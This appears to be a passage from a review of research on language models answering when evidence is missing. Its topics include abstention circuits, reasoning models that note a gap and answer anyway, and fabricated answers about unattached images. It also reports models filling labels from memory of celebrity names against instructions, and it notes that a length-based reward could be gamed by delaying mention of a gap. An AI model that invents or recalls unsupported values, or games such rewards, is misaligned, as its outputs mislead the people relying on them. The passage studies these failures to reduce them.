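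A large contribution doesn't show that a component helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues looked for components that do by giving each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's own weights unchanged and adjusted the gates in three stages:

1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
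2. Starting from that result, they added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed below 0.5 anyway, they called its component abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the result of the first stage, they added pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed above 0.5 anyway, they called its component commitment-promoting.

Gates on irrelevant components follow the pressure. The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that received the same label at least eight times. These components make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions alone give the same decision as the full margin 88% of the time.

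For both the questions the models wrongly answered and those they correctly declined, the total moved toward answering until about 80% of the way through the layers. It then fell sharply for the questions they declined, but kept rising until about 90% for the ones they answered before starting to fall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment to answering builds up early and that the later correction is often too weak to overturn it. This order differs from the one in Claude, where declining comes first and recognition suppresses it. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the studies used different models and methods.

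The evidence for the two labels is weaker. A component can count as abstention-promoting even if it favors answering on every question. One component in an appendix example adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. Its gate stays closed because the component does the most harm where the model should decline.

Removing components also gave results that don't fit the labels well. Without the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all test items switched from declining to answering and 3.4% switched the other way, although the label implies that models should decline more often. The margin also became much worse at separating the two types of question, so these components seem to help the model tell them apart instead of simply pushing it to answer. Removing the abstention-promoting components produced more answering on average, as expected, with 17.1% of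 items switching to an answer and 7.8% switching to a refusal. But Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for this difference, and the averages across the other eight models are 9.2% and 9.5%.

When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components by up to three times, the effects matched the components' labels more closely. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. At a thousandfold amplification, the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated needless refusals, while the abstention-promoting ones left unsupported answers largely unchanged. The researchers take this as a sign that the corrective signal is inherently weak. But a component amplified that much overwhelms the rest of the model, which never happens in normal use.

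### A policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. On held-out questions, decisions based on the margin alone were right 69.2% of the time, and decisions using the network were right 81.4% of the time, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components matters. A simple linear classifier on the circuit gained 10.6 points.

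The results differ widely between the tests, which the average does not show. The table gives error rates calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall. The margin's rate is before the arrow and the policy's is after it.

| Test | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |
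| All three | 30% → 25% | 32% → 13% |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer needless refusals. On SQuAD 2.0, the test most like reading a value from a document, the policy barely reduces unsupported answers, and on MuSiQue it more than doubles them. The signal isn't necessarily at fault, because the headline accuracy counts both errors equally and so rises whenever the policy removes more needless refusals than it adds unsupported answers. Someone building a dataset might weigh the two errors differently and set a stricter threshold.

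The circuit also doesn't contain everything that leads to an answer. In another example, a passage about a Scottish election stated that many of Labour's key figures had *not* returned to parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, strongly in favor of declining, but contributions from outside the circuit added about 6.6. This brought the full margin to +1.37, and the smallest Ministral model answered. The policy, however, correctly chose to decline.

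### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the same failure is sometimes visible there. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used questions that lack a necessary fact. In one, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The question is how many slices are left, but it doesn't give how many slices the pizza had.

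The models that Gu and colleagues call frontier models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The term is loose, since 18.6% is also the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model. For that model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, they had another language model check whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information. Its judgments agreed with human labels about 96% of the time.

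| What happened on questions with missing information | DeepSeek 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| The working never noted the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| The working noted the gap, but the model answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| The model declined | 18.6% | 21.1% |

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that two models needed at most about the first quarter of their working to identify missing information. Both still answered about 60% of the questions where they had noted the gap, often by estimating the missing number. If a question omits the number of students on a campus, for example, a model might assume a common figure and calculate from there. This is one way an invented value can arise, and a dataset that keeps only the final answer has no record of the assumption.

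Longer reasoning didn't help models decline. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions without long working. The reasoning versions did much worse on unanswerable questions relative to answerable ones. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The four models the researchers later trained wrote more working on unanswerable questions, with an average of 1,261 tokens compared with 1,055 on answerable ones.

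### Training models to act on the gap

Gu and colleagues tried three remedies. The first and simplest was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information before solving the problem. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses and training favors the ones with higher rewards. For an incomplete question, the reward was 1 for declining and 0 for answering. For a complete question, it was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining.

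These rewards still favor answering under moderate doubt. Suppose a model correctly answers every complete question, and let q be the probability that a question is missing information. Answering earns 1 − q on average and declining earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so declining is better only when q is above two thirds.

In the third remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first learned from 1,091 examples to begin its reasoning by listing what the question provides, checking for gaps and writing a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict was "unanswerable", the model had to stop and decline. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following this format and acting on its verdict, and lightly penalized long responses when it failed to decline an incomplete question.

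All figures in the table are percentages. "Noted" and "declined" refer to incomplete questions, and "correct" refers to complete ones.

| Method | DeepSeek: noted | Declined | Correct | Qwen3: noted | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
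| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

The prompt did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, and it is the only one of these methods available to someone who can't retrain the model. Judge-Then-Solve did best, but correct answers fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. With it, DeepSeek declined 7.6% of complete questions and Qwen3 declined 5.3%. If DeepSeek's rates applied to the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 300 of which give no mean age, the original model would supply about 244 unsupported ages. Judge-Then-Solve would supply about 35, but would also leave about 53 cells blank for reports that do give the age. That is a good trade-off for most analyses. However, the rates come from tests of math, science, history and medicine, and Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once.

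Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping soon after they identify a gap. If the working has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where accuracy is 1 if the model answers or declines correctly and 0 otherwise. A model that notes the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then correctly declines earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the mention of the gap, but the researchers found that the working got shorter while the gap appeared at about the same point or earlier.

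The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The abstract gives an average abstention gain of 14.7%, while the results section gives 17.5 percentage points. With the new reward, the models' written reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding accuracy alone lowered it by only 2 points and also improved abstention, so the main advantage of the new reward is that it saves computation without losing much accuracy. It requires a second language model to check each sentence during training.

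### Is the fault one of control?

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination on unanswerable questions as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model has signs that it can't answer but doesn't act on them. Gu and colleagues' results support this for some cases. If the original DeepSeek model had declined every time it noted a gap, its abstention rate would have risen from 18.6% to 45.3%. More than half of the incomplete questions would still have received an unsupported answer, because the model's working never mentioned the gap.

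Judge-Then-Solve led models both to act on gaps that the original models already noted and to note more gaps. These changes correspond to 27 and 43 points of the improvement for DeepSeek, and to 32 and 20 points for Qwen3. Some failures to notice gaps may also be failures of control, because a model that never checks for missing information can't find any. The prompt alone raised Qwen3's detection rate from 52.9% to 72.8%, and Judge-Then-Solve added almost nothing. Much of the ability was therefore present before training, but the model may be unable to recognize the remaining 27% of gaps.

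The internal evidence is harder to interpret. An average AUROC of 0.811 shows that unanswerable questions tend to have lower margins, but not that the model had a usable sign on each question it wrongly answered. Nguyen and colleagues define an unsupported commitment as answering despite such a sign, but they count every unanswerable question with a margin of zero or more, and some of those questions may have left no sign at all. Their policy provides a partial test because it uses the internal contributions directly, and it still answers 39% of unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions at its chosen threshold. In the Claude misfire, the recognition signal itself is misleading, because the model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question, so that error isn't purely a failure of control either.

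Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because tracing components requires access to a model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues extended their policy to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B and found an average gain of 6.3 points on two new tests, but their results on timing and removal cover only the ten smaller models. Among these, larger models were generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but the 14-billion-parameter Ministral answered 36% of unanswerable questions, compared with 24% for the 3-billion-parameter version. It also declined far fewer answerable questions, so the main difference was that it answered more questions of both types.

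The known-entity mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes it plausible that larger commercial models have similar signals. The error rates are much less likely to apply to those models, because they depend on how often post-training leads a model to answer rather than decline. For example, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini declined SimpleQA questions at very different rates.

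## What models do when evidence is missing from the context

How often a model gives an unsupported answer depends partly on how much evidence is missing. A document may cover the right subject without answering the question, a question may lack one necessary fact, or an attachment may never arrive. It also depends on how the request is worded and whether the model is allowed to answer "cannot tell".

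### Documents on the right subject

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the request, a technique called retrieval. The matches can be relevant but lack the information needed to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A page explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped or moved web addresses is on topic but doesn't name a laboratory.

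Joren and colleagues measured how models respond to such pages. They used the automatic rater that agreed with 93% of human labels to sort more than 1,400 questions by whether their documents were sufficient. The rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the question and the documents but not the correct answer. It lists the smaller questions involved, answers them, and then labels the documents sufficient or insufficient. The prompt includes one worked example; without it, agreement fell to 87%.

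The table shows what five models from 2024 did with 52 questions whose context people had judged insufficient.

| Model | Wrong | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

A single answer changes these figures by about 2 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The same models also answered between 3% and 25% of questions wrongly when the context was sufficient.

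On the larger question sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that, apart from mistakes by the rater, most of these answers came from knowledge learned in training. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the documents gave part of the information and the model supplied the rest from memory. For example, when one question asked about the star of a film and her role in a television series, the documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles.

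### Whether adding documents makes models less cautious

Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often when given documents, and they suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. But these figures include questions that the documents do answer. Gemini's 100% is for FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, and 77.4% of its contexts were sufficient to answer the question, so most of the fall is what a user would want.

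Rashtchian and Juan report stronger evidence. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure covers all questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. But at least 22.6% of the questions in each set had insufficient context. Even if all the errors made without context had fallen on those questions, their error rate would have been at most 45% (10.2/22.6). This is below 66.1%, so the insufficient context must have caused some of the wrong answers.

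A newer test suggests the opposite. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and let them search wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages answer 700 of the questions, while the other 300 concern features that the wiki documented only later.

One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, given no documents, invented a value of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that the item doesn't exist and so provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last response premise denial and count it as an error, since an item missing from old sources may exist now. This error would be easy to miss in a dataset because a 0 looks like a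 measurement.

Retrieving five passages significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. This result differs from Joren and colleagues' partly because the measure covers only questions that the models should decline. Gemma's errors on thin context show that the measure can't explain the whole difference, so the effect of adding documents probably varies with the model and the questions.

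Letting models judge their own context and request up to two more searches significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. A familiar setting also encouraged models to answer. Each question came with a short description of a player's situation, and all ten models tested without it abstained more often.

Thakur and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told models to answer only from the documents, which led the models to decline many answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been right, because the search failed to return the necessary passage for 9% of answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models declined when a passage was incomplete, but they often answered ambiguous questions from general knowledge. Rates of needless refusal also varied, from 12.0% for a large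 Qwen3 model to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Withholding answers after the model has given them

Joren and colleagues also tried withholding suspect answers. The simplest rule would be to withhold every answer for which the rater finds the context insufficient. They rejected this because it would discard many correct answers, and instead combined two signals in a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the chance that an answer is wrong:

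- **Sufficiency.** A smaller and cheaper rater labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
- **Self-rated confidence.** Open models produced 20 answers to each question and then judged five times whether the answer was correct. Commercial models gave their two most likely answers with a probability for each.

The user then sets a threshold for withholding answers. At most levels of coverage, a larger share of the answers given were correct with this method than with confidence alone. The gain was 2% to 10%, and was largest at the strictest thresholds for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. For Gemma on MuSiQue, where 18.4% of its answers were correct, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight and the gain was zero.

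The simple rule is better for filling a table from documents because it also removes recalled values. It would still lose some supported values, because the Gemini rater misclassified about 6.5% of the sufficient contexts in the hand-labeled set as insufficient.

Fine-tuning was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. Abstention fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training labels may explain this. Of the MuSiQue questions they used for testing, 55.4% had insufficient context. If the training questions were similar, about 700 others with insufficient context kept their original answers, so the model was trained on more examples of answering without enough evidence than of declining.

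### Questions with a missing premise

Some questions have no definite answer because they leave out a necessary fact. In an example from *AbstentionBench*, released in June 2025, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises or no known answer. The researchers created its math and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

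In a test of 20 models, larger models were almost no better at abstaining from answering. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Results varied much more between datasets. Models declined nearly all the questions in a set of well-known unknowns, but almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete information.

Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. A similar experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

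The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a saved version from each stage of post-training. The first two stages improved abstention on most types of question but reduced it on questions with missing context. It fell most when the model learned from example answers, and the researchers suggest that those examples included too few incomplete questions. The third stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention further.

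A prompt describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly lowering precision (the share of refusals that were appropriate). Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that a prompt can more than double the number of incomplete questions a model declines.

Larger models tested in 2026 were still little better at abstaining. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots, each paired with a photograph, and found that size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family. Models seem to find ambiguity much harder to notice than a missing object. Across six models, abstention averaged 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the photograph, but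 only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. In the Minecraft test without retrieval, turning on thinking significantly lowered correct abstention for 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it for none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, so the finding changes if denials count as abstentions. With retrieval, the effect differed between models. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the wider gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning models they tested to reasoning training. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reliably help, but the 24% fall reported in 2025 does not necessarily apply to every current model.

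### Missing facts in medicine and biology

A cautious model can still be of little use if it also declines cases that contain enough information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases, some complete enough to diagnose and some not. With thinking turned off, the model diagnosed 24.2% of the incomplete cases. A thinking budget of 128 tokens lowered this to 18.9%. With the largest budget, 2,048 tokens, the model diagnosed 23.2% of the incomplete cases and declined 71.4% of the complete ones.

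In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models an explicit way to decline by replacing the correct answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows how often models chose that option and their stated confidence. The last column gives the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly with high confidence.

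| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best rate of 38.2% is not an estimate for the models available at the end of 2026. GPT-5 chose the option half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence fell further from its level on the original questions, by about 12 points compared with about 5 for GPT-4o. A user who looked at confidence as well as the answers would therefore have had more warning from GPT-5.

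The experiment also removed only the correct option and left the clinical facts in the question intact, so a doctor might have preferred "none of the above". The models may have failed to reject a poor set of options rather than failed to notice missing information.

In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct answer among the options and added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. The models' accuracy and confidence barely changed. This is weak evidence of overconfidence because the questions were complete, so a model could reasonably disregard the warning.

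The study didn't test the altered questions without the "insufficient information" option, so it can't show how much the option helped. *MuninAI* (2026) describes another medical test, MedAbstain, in which offering an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or a cleverer prompt. But the rates in the table show that models can still fail to choose such an option most of the time.

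A fixed list of answers also lets a model reach the right one by elimination. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted the gene PECAM1 from a biology dataset and asked an AI agent which gene identified a certain type of cell. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks. On 18 questions of this kind, Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any data. Zhang and Li found that letting agents abstain helped with one type of failure, but no single remedy was enough.

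### Images that were never supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without any image. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did this more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly asked it to diagnose medical images that they had not attached. It tended to diagnose disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer.

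Most models reached the often-quoted rates of 90% to 100% only with an added instruction to act as a helpful assistant and base their statements on the visual evidence in the data. This instruction is common in tests of such models. It was meant to keep them close to the evidence, but it produced more unsupported answers, probably because it implied that there was some evidence. An instruction such as "Use only the attached report" could have the same effect if the report fails to attach, although Asadi and colleagues tested only images.

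Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than in the programming interfaces people use to process documents in bulk. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the request removed most of this difference. An automated system that inserts such a line without checking that the upload succeeded could therefore cause mirages.

Telling a model that the image is missing also changes its answers. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories of three benchmarks. When they removed images without notice, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Many of the models' unsupported answers were therefore correct, and comparing answers with and without the evidence can reveal such cases.

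*Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which included blank and unrelated images, reports similar mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models under a basic prompt. A separate program that checked whether the image suited the question brought the rate down to 7.5%.

### Training models to decline missing images

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H be the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by

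H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This difference is the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half of the answers are "yes", ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit per question. If the wording alone makes "yes" 95% likely, ignoring the image raises the loss by only 0.29 bits, so training does little to make the model use it. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never corrects the answers a model gives in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had a typical image for that question.

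The TIDE method has two training stages. In the first, the part of the model that links images to text learns to match each question with its correct image. In the second, the model sees each question four times: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. It is trained to answer when the image is correct and to decline in the other three cases.

The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models in 15 training runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. Before training, the models gave mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of questions with blank or wrong images. After training, they did so on 2.9% to 18.1%. The table gives averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

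| Image supplied | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Improvement is smallest for wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. An attachment mix-up could easily cause this error, and it would be hard to notice afterwards. An automatic judge scored all of these responses. Human checks suggest that it counted too many as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

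The rate of needless refusals also varied between runs, from 3.5% to 25.0% for this model. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined to answer 44.3% of questions that came with the correct image. Size helped here, unlike in *AbstentionBench*. The untrained Qwen model's mirage rate fell from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 28.1% with 72 billion.

Prompts could reduce mirages as much as training did, but with greater drawbacks. The next table compares the two methods on a separate set of 500 questions, using one of the four TIDE runs.

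| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blank or wrong image: answered | Correct image: declined |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain when necessary | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Instruction to judge first whether the image is suitable | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% |

An instruction to answer directly instead raised the original model's mirage rate to 89.9%. In another TIDE run, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%, so training made the model less sensitive to wording. Users can also adjust a trained model without retraining it by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In the run shown, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate to 10.3%.

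The choice of training examples mattered most. In experiments with the second stage alone, training only on questions with correct images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images stopped the model from answering questions about them, but it still answered 91.6% of questions with wrong images. Adding unanswerable questions about correct images, with refusals as the target, left the overall rate at 77.3%. With all three kinds of unsuitable image, the rate fell to 6.1%. If the same holds for documents, the fine-tuning data for an extraction model should include empty and mismatched files, with a blank as the correct output.

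## How familiarity changes what fills the gap

When the context lacks a value and a model fills the gap, it tends to use a recalled value if the subject is familiar and an invented one if it isn't. Whether it fills the gap at all also depends on the model and the request.

### Famous names in texts that omit the answer

Wang and Song directly tested the familiar case in October 2026. For each of 995 people with some of the most viewed pages on English Wikipedia, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's details, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others omitted occupation, age, country and gender, and mentioned only something like joining a choir. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna labeled these four attributes. Wang and Song instructed the models to use only what the text stated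 or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot_determine" otherwise.

The researchers also ran each text with up to four control names. One shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit and one was unrelated. The texts were otherwise identical, so any difference in the labels came from what the model associated with the name.

In a separate test, the models recognized 93% to 99% of the celebrities, but they never chose the remembered label when a text contradicted it. In the experiment with capital cities, open models gave the memorized answer about 30% of the time. The celebrity task was probably easier because a text about a plumber who shares a singer's name could be true, while a text that calls London the capital of Poland could not.

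When the text omitted the answer, Claude and Gemini always declined to label occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age bracket in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. It never did so for the unrelated names. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Luna labeled her occupation "entertainment", explaining that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer".

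Luna filled in occupations most often for people with lasting fame. The rate was 30.7% for those with sustained attention on Wikipedia and 7.3% for those with a single month of it, while total page views made no clear difference. People with lasting fame probably appear in more of a model's training text. Wang and Song also report no effect for the 14 celebrities Luna didn't recognize. At a rate of 17%, a group that small would show no effect about 7% of the time by chance, so the control names are better evidence.

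The reliable way to catch labels that Luna supplied from memory is to compare each label with the text. Nearly all of these labels were true, so a check against outside records would pass them. Human coders who recognize a celebrity might enter the same label, and a random audit sample would contain few short texts about famous people.

### How instructions change the rate

Wang and Song then either added one sentence to the request or replaced the name with a placeholder. The table shows how often Luna supplied the celebrity's details when the text omitted them.

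| Change to the request | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Annotators with low accuracy will lose their place | 25.7% | 23.1% | 16.6% |
| Bonus for every specific label | 29.3% | 27.4% | 14.6% |
| Reminder that the person may only share a celebrity's name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Placeholder instead of the name | 0% | 0% | 0% |

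The bonus rewards guessing, so its effect is unsurprising. The warning about accuracy is more concerning, because a researcher might include one to encourage careful work. If "accurate" means true of the world, it is reasonable to fill the gap from memory, and about 97.6% of the labels Luna supplied under this warning were true. A safer instruction would define accuracy as agreement with the text. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1% under all three added pressures.

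Both safeguards removed the problem for these three attributes. When pronouns in the text indicated gender, however, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, while the placeholder raised it to 100%. Placeholders require software that finds names reliably, and they don't suit tasks that depend on knowing who the person is. Running a sample of texts with and without names is a simple way to check whether names affect the labels.

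A model that leaves these cells blank may still respond to a name in other ways. In a mock screening of job applicants where the notes contained only hobbies, Gemini rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher for leadership than those with ordinary names, who averaged 1.08 on a ten-point scale. Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests in the data reserved for confirmation.

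The models also guessed gender from unfamiliar names. Under the standard instructions, Luna gave a gender in about a third of the texts that didn't indicate one. A first name alone can suggest a gender to a model familiar with that type of name, so these guesses aren't memories of particular people.

### Company filings and wearable sensors

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for recalled information in a more open-ended task. In their benchmark, DDR-Bench, a model explores a database with its own queries and reports what it finds. The databases contain hospital records, readings from wearable devices and US companies' annual filings.

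The researchers sampled 1,850 findings from ten models and compared each one with all of the model's input. They counted findings that contained true information the model could not have derived from the data. Across the models, the rate averaged 4.0% for company filings, 2.6% for hospital records and 1.2% for wearable data. Six of the ten models had no such findings in the wearable data.

In the filings, models often attributed a financial change to a real event, such as an acquisition, that the data didn't mention. Models can recall such events because large companies get news coverage, but there is no such coverage of an anonymous participant's sleep. Models made a different error with the hospital records, where some queries returned only part of a medication list and models added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. Because the patients were anonymous, these additions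 were correct guesses based on general medical knowledge.

The differences are small. Each rate for one model and one database is based on about 60 findings, so one finding changes it by more than 1.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also reworded the column names, which may have made recall less likely. More importantly, they counted only true additions, so the low rate for wearable data shows that models seldom recalled facts there, but the models may still have invented some.

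### Concepts that do not exist

A concept that doesn't exist is as unfamiliar as a concept can be, and any description of it is invented. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 such concepts, including "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept a concept only if its exact wording never appeared in a 2.3-trillion-token text collection.

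They asked whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. A response counted as a hallucination unless it declined in some way. The table shows hallucination rates for four models on invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
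| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-OSS almost always expressed doubt when asked whether a term exists, but gave a place of origin for nearly three quarters of the same terms. Asking where something originated presupposes that it exists. A dataset column called "year founded" likewise presupposes that there is an organization and that someone founded it. For lists that may contain misspelled or mistaken names, it makes sense to ask first whether the model recognizes the entry.

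Larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave a place for 16% of invented events and works, compared with 43% for the 32-billion version. Specialist training also had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, down from 90% for the general version, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of invented legal terms, up from 64%.

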